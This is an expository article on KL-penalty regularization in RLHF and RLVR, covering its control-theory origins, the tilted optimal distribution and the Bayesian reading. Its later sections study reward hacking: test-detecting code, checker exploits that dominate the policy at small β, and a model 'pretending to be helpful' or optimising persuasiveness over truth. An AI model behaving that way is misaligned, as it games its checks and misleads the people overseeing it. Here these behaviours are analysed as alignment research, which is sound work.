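# KL regularization and anchoring to the pretrained model in reinforcement learning of language models

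## The language model, the reward and the reference model

KL regularization is a technique used in training language models by reinforcement learning. The model receives a reward for good responses, minus a penalty that grows as its behaviour moves away from that of a second model, called the reference model. "KL" stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

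A language model starts out as a predictor of text. Reinforcement learning then makes rewarded outputs more probable, and the KL penalty became the most common way to limit how far this changes the model. Many newer recipes for reasoning models and tool-using agents omit the penalty, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* of his post-training course. How much the trained model still resembles the original predictor depends on what pretraining produced, what each training step changes and which distance, if any, the recipe limits.

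### Pretraining

In pretraining, a model processes a very large body of text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts its parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Multiplying these next-token probabilities gives the probability of a whole passage:

p(x₁ x₂ … xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

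The resulting base model is therefore a distribution over texts. Given a prompt as the opening words, it defines a distribution over responses, which can be sampled one token at a time. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, treated GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, as a policy in this way before training it further.

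A distribution over texts does not behave like an assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts Meta's large base model Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to other politicians, a law on internet gambling and a calendar entry for 2009. This is a poor answer but quite a reasonable guess at a web page containing those words.

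### One step of reinforcement learning

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero on 32 questions per step, sampling 16 responses to each, for 512 responses in all (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). A program scored every response. The algorithm then calculated each response's advantage by subtracting a baseline from its score and dividing the difference by a standard deviation. The baseline was the average score of the 16 responses to the same question, and the standard deviation was that of the same 16 scores.

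Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are correct and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the correct responses and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones, in proportion to these advantages. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, whether or not it affected the outcome. If all 16 responses get the same score, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes this point about rewards that fail to separate responses.

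Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, computes the baseline this way. The older Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) instead trains a separate network to estimate the expected reward. Both algorithms are on-policy, meaning that they train the model on its own samples, whereas pretraining uses text written by people. A response that the model never samples therefore can never earn reward.

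### Learned rewards and checked rewards

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from another neural network, called the reward model. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write example responses and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learned to predict which response they would prefer. Any two contractors agreed about 73% of the time. The reward was therefore an estimate of a fairly noisy judgement, and it was most trustworthy on text similar to the responses that people had ranked.

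Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the term, describes a checker that gives 10 points for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, applied to roughly 30,000 prompts in mathematics and precise instruction following. The rest of the objective, including the KL penalty, is the same as in RLHF. A checker remains reliable when the writing becomes strange, but it gives full marks to any response that passes the check, regardless of how it does so. Some recipes use both kinds of reward. For example, the last reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 combined rule-based scores with learned reward models.

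### KL divergence

The KL divergence from one distribution to another is the average, over samples from the first, of the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Take a prompt with two possible answers. The reference model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each, and the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Averaging over the policy's samples gives the reverse KL:

KL(policy || reference) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats

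Averaging over the reference model's samples gives the forward KL:

KL(reference || policy) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 nats

The gap between reverse and forward KL widens as the policy becomes more one-sided. If the reference model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each and the policy gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the reverse KL is about 0.64 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and the forward KL is about 1.61. As the policy's probability of "no" approaches zero, the reverse KL approaches ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the forward KL grows without limit. A reverse KL penalty therefore stays finite, and is sometimes rather small, even when the policy abandons an answer that the reference model would often have given.

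If a policy keeps only a subset of the reference model's responses, in their original proportions, and the reference model produces a response in that subset with probability q, then the reverse KL is ln(1/q). Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 8 nats in one experiment. A policy could reach 8 nats by keeping only a subset that contains about one in 3,000 of the reference model's samples.

For whole responses the arithmetic is simple, because the logarithm turns a product of token probabilities into a sum:

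ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = Σₜ ln [π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)]

Here π is the policy, π_ref the reference model, x the prompt and y the response. Total KL therefore grows with length if the average gap per token stays the same. The continuations in the 8-nat experiment were 24 tokens long, so the KL averaged a third of a nat per token. At that rate, a response of 32,768 tokens, the initial limit for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, would accumulate nearly 11,000 nats. A total of 8 nats over a response of that length would average about 0.0002 nats per token, which would be hard to notice in any one sentence. A KL figure is therefore hard to interpret unless it is given with the response length or stated to be per token.

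### The penalised objective

With these pieces, the standard objective is to find the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | x) || π_ref(· | x))

where r is the reward, E denotes the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses, and the coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty. At β = 0 only the reward remains. The policy that maximises the full expression is the reference distribution reweighted by exp(r/β), the "tilted" distribution.

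Ziegler and colleagues put the penalty into the reward itself, replacing each response's reward r with r − β ln(π/π_ref). Suppose β is 0.1 and a correct answer has a reward of 1. If the policy gives that answer about 7.4 times the probability that the reference does, the log-ratio is 2 and the reward falls to 0.8. A response that is less probable under the policy than under the reference gets a small bonus instead, but the average penalty over the policy's samples is never negative.

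Values of β from different papers are not directly comparable, partly because rewards differ in scale. In the objective as written, a β of 0.05 with the 10-point reward of *Tulu 3* has the same effect as a β of 0.005 with a 1-point reward. Papers also handle response length differently. Ouyang and colleagues applied β to the log-ratio of the whole response, while the GRPO formula in *DeepSeekMath* averages the penalty over the response's tokens and places it in the training loss, outside the reward.

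### Two distances that are easy to confuse

A typical training run compares the policy with both the reference model and the version of the policy that generated the latest samples. In the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run, the policy generated 8,192 responses at a time, which the training code split into 16 batches of 512, one for each update. By the sixteenth update, the policy was fifteen updates past the version that had generated the responses. The updated policy then generated the next set of responses and became the new comparison point. The reference model, meanwhile, stayed fixed for 400 steps.

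The GRPO formula contains both distances. The importance ratio divides a response's probability under the current policy by its probability under the version that sampled it, and clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio beyond a set range. The KL term compares the current policy with the reference. A limit on the first distance is called a trust region. *TROLL* (2025) imposes one explicitly by keeping the KL divergence from the previous policy below a threshold at every token.

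A trust region limits the size of each update but does not bound the total change over many updates. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the displacement, so a hundred equal steps in one direction produce roughly ten thousand times the divergence of a single step. A penalty on divergence from a fixed reference model discourages this accumulated change.

The literature uses "trust region" and "reference" inconsistently. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the penalty towards the supervised fine-tuned model as a trust-region penalty. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) defines a trust region around a "fixed reference policy" but says this reference is typically the previous policy. A penalty towards a recent version of the model can also be mistaken for anchoring to the pretrained one. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026)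 reports that GRPO collapsed under sparse rewards without a reverse-KL penalty, but the models in those experiments were trained from scratch and had no pretrained reference, so the penalty measured distance from the version that produced the samples. The result is evidence for limiting step size and has no bearing on whether a model should stay close to its pretrained version.

Whether clipping and the reference penalty both limit the policy depends on the training recipe. Lambert points out that PPO and GRPO runs often take only one gradient step per batch. When that step is computed, the policy is still the version that generated the batch, so clipping never applies and the reference penalty is the only active limit in the objective.

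### What the reference model is

The reference model is often not the base model, as four well-documented runs show.

| Run | Reference model | Training between base model and reference |
|---|---|---|
| Style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues | GPT-2 with its sampling temperature lowered to 0.7, which favours likely tokens | Fine-tuning on a corpus of books |
| InstructGPT, from Ouyang and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuned GPT-3 | Fine-tuning on written demonstrations |
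| RLVR stage of *Tulu 3* | The preference-tuned model at the start of the stage | Supervised fine-tuning, then training on preference pairs |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from *DeepSeek-R1* | Presumably the base model at first, then a recent checkpoint every 400 steps | None at first, then the reinforcement learning itself |

Suppose that fine-tuning has taught a model to open every reply with a phrase that the base model would produce once in a thousand times. If this fine-tuned model is the reference, a policy identical to it has a KL divergence of zero from the reference and at least 6.9 nats from the base model. Adding the policy's KL from the reference to the reference's KL from the base model does not generally bound the policy's KL from the base model, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. The starting point also affects how far a policy moves during training. In *Tulu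 3*, runs from a supervised checkpoint and from a preference-tuned one reached the same level of verifiable reward on grade-school mathematics, but at the same β the first moved further from its own reference. A low KL in a training log shows that the policy has stayed near the reference the developers chose, which may itself be some way from the pretrained model.

### What "predictor-like" means

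A model is predictor-like to the extent that its responses resemble samples from the distribution it learned in pretraining, given the prompt. At the other end of the scale is a system whose outputs are selected for their effect on reward. A more predictor-like model is not necessarily better. For example, Ouyang and colleagues' labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Researchers cannot directly measure how predictor-like a model is, so they rely on indirect signs.

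Next-token training encourages calibration because it rewards probabilities that match frequencies. Of the answers to which a good predictor gives 70%, about 70% should be correct. A reward for correct answers has no such effect. Suppose one answer is right with probability 0.7 and its only rival with probability 0.3. If a correct answer scores one point, sampling the answers in those proportions scores 0.58 on average, while always giving the first scores 0.7. For the same reason, the reward discourages diversity, the variety among repeated responses to one prompt. In a predictor, this variety should match that of the text it learned from.

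The likelihood of the trained model's responses under the base model is a more direct sign of departure from the base model. A single sentence repeated over and over can score higher than any ordinary paragraph, so an unusually high likelihood is as much a sign of departure as an unusually low one.

The last sign is the absence of reward-directed behaviour that pretraining text would not contain. A plausible example is code that detects a unit test and prints the expected answer, but programmers occasionally write such code, and a base model may well write it when given a story about a cheating programmer. It is therefore informative to compare how often the trained model and the base model show the behaviour on the same prompts.

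## Where the KL penalty came from

The KL penalty comes from control theory, where it made a difficult class of problems solvable. About ten years later, researchers began using the same mathematics to preserve what a model had learned from data, first with melodies and then with text.

### Linearly solvable decision problems

In a Markov decision problem, a system moves between states and a controller influences the moves to keep the total expected cost low. In 2006 the cognitive scientist Emanuel Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, described a version that reduces to linear equations. It starts from the passive dynamics, which are the probabilities p(j | i) of moving from state i to state j when the controller does nothing. The controller can replace these with almost any other probabilities u(j | i), but it cannot make an impossible move possible. Each step costs

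q(i) + KL(u(· | i) || p(· | i))

where q(i) is the cost of being in state i. Todorov interprets the KL term as a price. When the system moves to state j, the controller pays ln[u(j | i)/p(j | i)], or collects that amount if it had made the move less likely. Ziegler and colleagues later subtracted the same log-ratio, multiplied by β, from a language model's reward.

If changing the dynamics were free, the controller could simply send the system to the cheapest state with certainty, as *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) points out. The KL cost rules this out, and it also makes the best policy easy to derive. Let v(i) be the cost-to-go, meaning the lowest expected total cost from state i onwards. The Bellman equation sets it equal to the cost of the present step plus the expected cost-to-go after it:

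v(i) = q(i) + min over u of Σⱼ u(j | i) · { ln[u(j | i)/p(j | i)] + v(j) }

Now substitute z(j) = exp(−v(j)), which is large where the remaining cost is small. Since v(j) = −ln z(j), the expression in braces becomes ln[u(j | i) / (p(j | i) z(j))]. Dividing p(j | i) z(j) by its total over all next states, Z(i) = Σₖ p(k | i) z(k), turns it into a probability distribution, and the sum in the Bellman equation becomes

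KL(u(· | i) || p(· | i) z(·)/Z(i)) − ln Z(i)

Only the KL term depends on u. It is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions are equal, so the best controlled probabilities are

u*(j | i) = p(j | i) z(j) / Z(i)

What remains of the Bellman equation is v(i) = q(i) − ln Z(i). Changing the signs and exponentiating gives

z(i) = exp(−q(i)) · Σⱼ p(j | i) z(j)

The minimisation is gone, and each state's z is a weighted sum of the z values of the states that can follow it. Todorov derived the same equations using a Lagrange multiplier.

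He also used them to find shortest paths. The passive dynamics were a random walk on a grid, with a fixed cost for every step before the destination. With a step cost of 50, the cost-to-go divided by 50 and rounded down matched the exact distances. With a step cost of 1, the results were larger because the penalty for deviating from the random walk was no longer negligible. Multiplying every state cost by 50 has the same effect on the controller as dividing β by 50.

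Other researchers reached similar results in different ways. Hilbert Kappen's path-integral control deals with continuous motion under Gaussian noise, while Konrad Rawlik, Marc Toussaint and Sethu Vijayakumar treated control as probabilistic inference. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), a tutorial covering several of these methods, concludes that they share the same underlying framework and objective despite their different derivations.

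### The same equations for text

A language model fits this framework neatly, since adding a token to a prefix always leads to exactly one new prefix.

| Control problem | Language model |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the tokens written so far (the prefix) |
| Passive dynamics | The base model's next-token probabilities |
| Controlled dynamics | The policy's next-token probabilities |
| Cost of the final state | −reward/β |
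| Cost of every earlier state | Zero |

Todorov's cost has no β, but *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2014) multiplies the state cost by a parameter that balances it against the KL term and corresponds to 1/β. If the reference is a fine-tuned model, that model replaces the base model in the table.

For a finished response, z is exp(reward/β). Working backwards one token at a time, the recursion averages z over the base model's choices, so that

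z(prefix) = E[exp(reward/β)], with the base model writing the rest of the response

The optimal policy then follows from the formula for u*:

π*(token | prefix) = p(token | prefix) · z(prefix + token) / z(prefix)

Over a whole response these factors multiply out to the tilted distribution.

Suppose that the base model begins its response with token A 90% of the time and with token B 10% of the time. It goes on to succeed in 5% of cases after A and 50% of cases after B. Success has a reward of 1, failure has a reward of 0, and β is 0.5, so exp(reward/β) is about 7.39 for a success and 1 for a failure:

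z(A) = 0.95 · 1 + 0.05 · 7.39 ≈ 1.32

z(B) = 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 7.39 ≈ 4.19

z(start) = 0.9 · 1.32 + 0.1 · 4.19 ≈ 1.61

The optimal probability of B is 0.1 · 4.19/1.61, or about 0.26. A is still the more common opening, with probability 0.74, even though the base model succeeds ten times as often after B. The probabilities of later tokens shift in the same way, and the overall success rate rises from 9.5% to about 44%.

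A policy could succeed every time by producing only the base model's successful responses that begin with B. These make up 5% of the base model's samples, so the KL would be ln 20, or about 3 nats, and the penalty would be 1.5. The net score would be −0.5, compared with 0.095 for the unchanged base model and about 0.24 for the optimal policy. With a β of 5, the probability of B would rise only to 0.11. With a β of 0.1, it would reach about 0.53. A smaller β would barely raise it further, because nearly half of the base model's successes begin with A.

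Nobody can calculate z this way for a real language model. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10¹¹³ continuations of 24 tokens. Reinforcement learning has to work from samples instead, and would reach the policy that the recursion describes if it optimised the penalised reward perfectly.

### Sequence Tutor

The mathematics works with any reference distribution, but the choice of reference changes what the penalty does. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar used the policy from the previous iteration, which makes each update conservative, as a trust region does. A uniform distribution would only reward randomness. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) used a network pretrained on data.

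Their network had learned to predict the next note in melodies taken from 30,000 songs. It tended to get stuck, and 63% of its notes were in excessively repeated passages. The researchers wrote a reward based on rules of composition, such as staying in key and avoiding repetition, but they thought these rules described good music incompletely. They feared that reinforcement learning would overwrite what the network had learned from real songs, as they believed it had in earlier work on translation and dialogue. They therefore maximised the reward divided by a constant c, which is equivalent to β, minus the KL divergence from a frozen copy of the original network.

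Repetition fell to almost nothing. When a model was trained with the reward alone, its notes ended up with a typical probability of about 0.026 under the original network, roughly what choosing at random among the 38 available actions would give. The penalised models all stayed above this level, and listeners preferred their melodies to those of the original network. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty preserved some of what the network had learned, but not how much this improved the music, because the listening test did not include the reward-only model.

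An experiment with molecules, written as strings of characters, was less successful. Jaques and colleagues noticed that the model could exploit the reward by producing a single nitrogen atom repeatedly or long chains of carbon, so they penalized both in the reward. The final model still favoured simple molecules with a lot of carbon. The share of valid molecules rose from 30% to 36%, but the average drug-likeness score fell from 0.68 to 0.42. Jaques and colleagues attribute this partly to the high probability of carbon in the pretrained network. The KL penalty is very small for an exploit that the reference model would often produce anyway.

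### Human preferences and the adaptive coefficient

Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty from this work to GPT-2. They wanted it to keep the policy's output varied and within the range of text on which the reward model was reliable. In their style tasks, the penalty also helped define the task. Labellers judged only whether a continuation was positive or vividly descriptive, and the researchers relied on the KL term to keep it coherent and on topic.

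Ziegler and colleagues tested what happened without the penalty by training a model on a sentiment classifier's score alone. Given three unrelated story openings, the model produced the same string of words each time, including "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated this kind of output 99.97% positive. The negative KL divergence equals the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, plus the average log-probability of its responses under the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues also tried rewarding entropy alone and still got gibberish, so coherence depended on staying close to the reference model.

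A programming error showed the limits of this protection. It reversed the sign of the reward, but the penalty still regularised the model towards natural language. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The penalty kept the text fluent but did not stop the reversed reward from determining its content.

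Choosing β was also difficult, because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference. In some experiments the team therefore chose a target distance and let a feedback controller adjust β during training:

eₜ = clip((KLₜ − KL_target)/KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)

βₜ₊₁ = βₜ · (1 + 0.1 · eₜ)

Here KLₜ is the current divergence from the reference, and "clip" limits the relative error to 20% in either direction. If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 11, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 20 nats, the error of 1 is clipped to 0.2 and β rises by 2%. At that maximum rate β takes about 35 updates to double, so a single noisy measurement has little effect. The team set the target at 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness, but used a fixed β of 0.1 or 0.03 for summarisation.

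The controller adjusts β during training. If the reward grows tenfold, the controller will eventually raise β by about the same factor and return the policy to the same distance. The controller does not guarantee that a run stays near its target. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) describes training with an adaptive coefficient that started between 0.2 and 0.4. The researchers still discarded any run that finished above a KL of 20, because in their experience such runs tended to earn reward through repetition.

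### From summaries to InstructGPT

By 2020 the reference model was one already trained for the task. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned GPT-3-style models on summaries of Reddit posts, then penalised divergence from the fine-tuned model, with β at 0.05 in both main runs. Like Ziegler and colleagues, they were worried about losing variety and about producing outputs unlike those the reward model had seen in training. When they varied β, labellers' preference for the summaries rose with further optimisation at first, then fell. The concern about unfamiliar outputs applies only to a learned reward, which partly explains why later recipes with programmatic checkers could drop the penalty.

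Developers often chose the coefficient by trial and error. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), the researchers adjusted β by hand until the KL fell in a range they considered reasonable, and settled on 0.02 for most runs. The feedback controller had made roughly the same kind of adjustment automatically.

Ouyang and colleagues kept the penalty in InstructGPT to limit over-optimisation of the reward model, but they also had a different problem. Reinforcement learning had made the model worse on public language-processing benchmarks. To repair this, they mixed ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning, giving the objective

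E[r(x, y) − β ln(π(y | x)/π_SFT(y | x))] + γ · E[ln π(x)]

where π_SFT is the supervised fine-tuned model. The average in the last term runs over pretraining text, and γ sets its weight. This term is the pretraining objective again.

The KL penalty applies only to the policy's own responses to the training prompts, so it does not directly limit changes elsewhere. It also pulls the policy towards the supervised model, so it cannot restore anything that supervised fine-tuning damaged. The pretraining term covers a much wider range of text and does not involve the supervised model. Maximising it is equivalent to minimising the forward KL from the distribution of pretraining text to the policy.

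Ouyang and colleagues called the models trained with both terms InstructGPT. Adding the pretraining updates made little difference to labellers' preferences overall, although the larger models did slightly worse with them on prompts customers had written for GPT-3.

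## What the penalised objective asks the model to become

The recursion from control theory gives the best policy one token at a time. A shorter derivation for whole responses reaches the same policy and shows how far any other policy falls short of it.

### Deriving the tilted distribution

For a prompt x, the tilted distribution is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the total of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

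r(x, y) = β ln[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

Now substitute this into the penalised objective. The π_ref terms cancel, leaving

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π || π_ref) = β ln Z(x) − β · KL(π || π*)

Z does not depend on the policy, so maximising the objective is the same as minimising the reverse KL from the policy to π*. That KL is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π* is the unique optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) points out that if a model cannot represent π* exactly, the best policy it can reach is the one with the smallest reverse KL to π*. Lambert stresses that the equivalence holds only while the penalty is in the objective.

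Suppose that the base model is the reference and succeeds 10% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure and a β of 0.5. The weights exp(reward/β) are then 7.39 and 1, as in the earlier example with tokens A and B:

Z = 0.1 · 7.39 + 0.9 · 1 ≈ 1.64

success rate = 0.1 · 7.39/1.64 ≈ 0.45

KL = 0.45 ln(0.45/0.1) + 0.55 ln(0.55/0.9) ≈ 0.41 nats

The penalty is half of 0.41, or about 0.20, so the net score is about 0.25, against 0.10 for the unchanged base model.

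*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same optimum with a Lagrange multiplier. This derivation shows why the optimum stops at 45%. At the optimum, reward minus β times the log-ratio is the same for every response. In this example it is about 0.25 for both successes and failures, so moving probability from one to the other would not increase the objective.

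### Large and small β

With a pass-or-fail reward, the optimum multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β). For a base success rate of 10%, this gives:

| β | Success rate at the optimum | KL from the base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | 0.002 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 94% | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.30 |

As β grows, the optimum approaches the base model. As β approaches zero, it approaches the base model conditioned on success, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. Drawing responses from the base model and discarding the failures gives samples from the filtered model without any training. If the base model succeeds 10% of the time, the filtered model's KL from it is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, and Dymetman proves that every other policy that always succeeds has a larger KL.

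When β is exactly zero, every policy that always succeeds has the same score, whether it keeps the full variety of the base model's correct answers or always repeats one of them. Any positive β breaks this tie in favour of the filtered model.

Lambert explains that when the reward has many levels, a small β concentrates the policy on the highest-scoring responses the reference can produce. If two essays score 0.9 and 1.0 and are equally likely under the reference, a β of 0.5 makes the higher-scoring one about 1.2 times as likely as the other, and a β of 0.02 makes it about 148 times as likely. With the smaller β, the policy is close to the base model conditioned on writing the highest-scoring essay it can, which is a much more unusual condition than writing a good essay.

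The optimal policy keeps the base model's odds between any two responses with the same reward. Suppose the base model answers correctly 10% of the time and gives a wrong answer that the checker accepts, an exploit, 1% of the time. One in eleven accepted responses is an exploit, and this proportion is the same at every β. As β falls, the share of exploits among all responses rises from 1% towards 9%, because rejected responses become rarer.

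### The Bayesian reading

In Bayesian inference, multiplying a prior by the likelihood of some evidence and renormalising gives a posterior. The tilted distribution has this form. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, take the pretrained model as the prior and exp(reward/β) as the likelihood. Training then amounts to variational inference, which searches a family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same equivalence to an agent's whole trajectory.

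Korbak and colleagues give an example in which the optimum is exactly a Bayesian posterior. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1, the optimum is the pretrained model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive. This makes a text with a 90% chance of being inoffensive ten times more probable, relative to one with a 9% chance, than it was under the pretrained model. With a β of 0.5 the factor is a hundred, as if two independent judges had both found the text inoffensive. A β of 0.02 is equivalent to fifty such judges agreeing.

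Without the penalty, the optimum is degenerate. If one response has the highest reward, the best policy produces it every time. Korbak and colleagues argue that this is a flaw in the objective, since it would remain even with perfect exploration and a reward that fully captured human preferences. They partly accept that always giving the best answer is what users want in tasks such as translation and summarisation, but note that a full distribution also expresses the model's uncertainty, and that comparing several sampled answers often works better than taking the most probable one.

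"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" also argues that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. It attributes the success of RLHF to the divergence term, because maximising reward without one makes language models degenerate, while methods outside reinforcement learning that minimise a divergence work well. The gibberish in Ziegler and colleagues' unpenalised sentiment experiment fits this account. However, the argument concerns the optimum, and a training run may end far from it. Many newer recipes also work without the penalty.

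Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian reading offers little help with choosing β. They also mention an unexplained pattern in RLHF experiments, where average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL from the starting model. Tilting produces this pattern in the simple case where rewards under the reference follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The optimum then raises the average reward by σ²/β at a KL of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ√(2 · KL). Real runs may not pass through such optima.

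### The case that the result is still a predictor

A model that continues a prompt is still a predictor, with its prediction conditioned on the prompt. A reward can express conditions that are difficult to put in a prompt, such as "a careful reader would approve of this text". *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis", according to which RLHF produces a predictive model that implements some conditional of the pretrained distribution, rather than, for example, an agent. If the equivalence found by Korbak and colleagues held in practice, a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true.

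The best argument for this view is that the optimal policy keeps the base model's relative probabilities among equally rewarded responses. If all correct proofs earn the same reward and 30% of the base model's correct proofs use induction, then 30% of the optimal policy's correct proofs will too. Among such responses, the optimal policy therefore preserves what the model learned in pretraining about how features of text occur together.

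In the Alignment Forum comments on *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*, by Buck (2022), davidad argued that raters reward answers that look well reasoned, and that in ordinary text, looking well reasoned correlates with being well reasoned. He thought filtering a predictor's outputs would preserve this correlation, while reinforcement learning would break it by optimising the appearance directly. Buck replied that the optimum under a KL penalty is the predictor's own distribution with each answer reweighted according to its reward. He saw no general reason why this should be worse than sampling many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one.

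Buck's reply holds for the exact optimum. Sam Marks constructed an example in which a model divides a fixed amount of influence among three components, one of which produces persuasive text without regard to truth. If that component is the most persuasive, reinforcement learning gives it all the influence and truthfulness falls to zero, whereas filtering for persuasive outputs would have increased truthfulness. As Marks noted, his model cannot represent the tilted distribution, so the example shows what can go wrong when a policy can only approximate it.

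Even if training produces an exact conditional of the pretrained model, it may be hard to tell which conditional it is. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a reward for helpfulness fits both "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". If the two earn the same reward, the optimum keeps them in the same proportion as the reference model.

### A likelihood by stipulation

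Korbak and colleagues define exp(reward) as the probability that a response is "optimal", so the reward is not evidence in the usual sense. This definition requires rewards of zero or less. If the reward has a known maximum, subtracting that maximum from every reward meets the requirement without changing the optimum. For a checker that gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the likelihoods are then 1 and exp(−1/β).

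This is the likelihood for a test that always passes correct answers and passes wrong ones at a rate of exp(−1/β). That error rate is 13.5% when β is 0.5 and about 2 in 10²² when β is 0.02. With the 13.5% rate and a 10% prior, Bayes' rule gives 45%, as before. Developers choose β because training works well with it, not by measuring a test's error rate, so the "posterior" may not be a reasonable belief.

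The formula can also describe any policy that gives every response some probability. Such a policy π is the exact optimum for the reward β ln(π/π_ref), and hence a "posterior" with the base model as its prior. This is true of a relentless optimiser of some score as well as a gently adjusted predictor. How predictor-like the optimum is therefore depends on the size of the reward relative to β and on which responses the reward favours.

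LawrenceC, commenting on Buck's post, gave an example with an extreme reward. A model can produce a million ordinary sentences, with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one adversarial sentence with a mistaken reward of 100,000. All the sentences are equally likely at first. Conditioning on a reward above 99 produces the adversarial sentence only about once in 10,000 samples. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy produces it more than half the time at any β below about 7,200. No value of β gives a useful result, because any β above this is so large that the average reward of the ordinary sentences rises only from 50 to about 50.1. Capping the reward at 100 would solve the problem by giving the adversarial sentence no more weight than the best ordinary ones.

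### How rare a behaviour the reward can promote

The same calculation gives a general measure of anchoring strength. Suppose that a behaviour has probability q under the reference and earns Δ more reward than every alternative. Its odds at the optimum are

[q/(1 − q)] · exp(Δ/β)

It makes up most of the optimal policy's output once Δ/β exceeds ln[(1 − q)/q], which for a rare behaviour is practically ln(1/q). With a reward advantage of 1, the thresholds are:

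| β | Lowest base probability at which the behaviour dominates |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 12% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 490 million |
| 0.02 | e⁻⁵⁰, or 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

If the reference model gives each token of a 25-token sentence a probability of 0.135, the whole sentence has a probability of about e⁻⁵⁰. With a β of 0.02, a one-point reward advantage would be enough to make the optimal policy produce that exact sentence about half the time, whatever the prompt's usual answers were. With the 10-point reward of *Tulu 3* and a β of 0.05, Δ/β is 200 and a sentence would need a reference probability of only about 10⁻⁸⁷ to be produced that often, so a penalty of this size barely constrains the optimal policy.

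The anchor is strong where the model already has an honest way to earn the reward and very weak where it does not, because an exploit's growth depends on its reward advantage over the alternatives. Suppose that a model solves a coding task honestly 10% of the time and exploits the tests one time in a million. Both earn the full reward, so exploits remain one in 100,000 of the accepted responses at any β. On a task where honest success has a probability of 10⁻¹², the same exploit outnumbers honest solutions a million to one, and with a β of 0.02 it makes up almost all of the model's responses.

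### Why training stops short of the optimum

Real runs seldom get near these extremes, partly because a policy has to sample a behaviour before the reward can reinforce it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained on 204,800 responses in each 400-step period, during which the reference stayed fixed. If the policy had stayed at the base model for a whole period, a behaviour with a probability of e⁻⁵⁰ would be expected to appear about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ times. Training can make a rare behaviour more likely by first reinforcing common behaviours that lead to it, but many high-reward responses will never be sampled.

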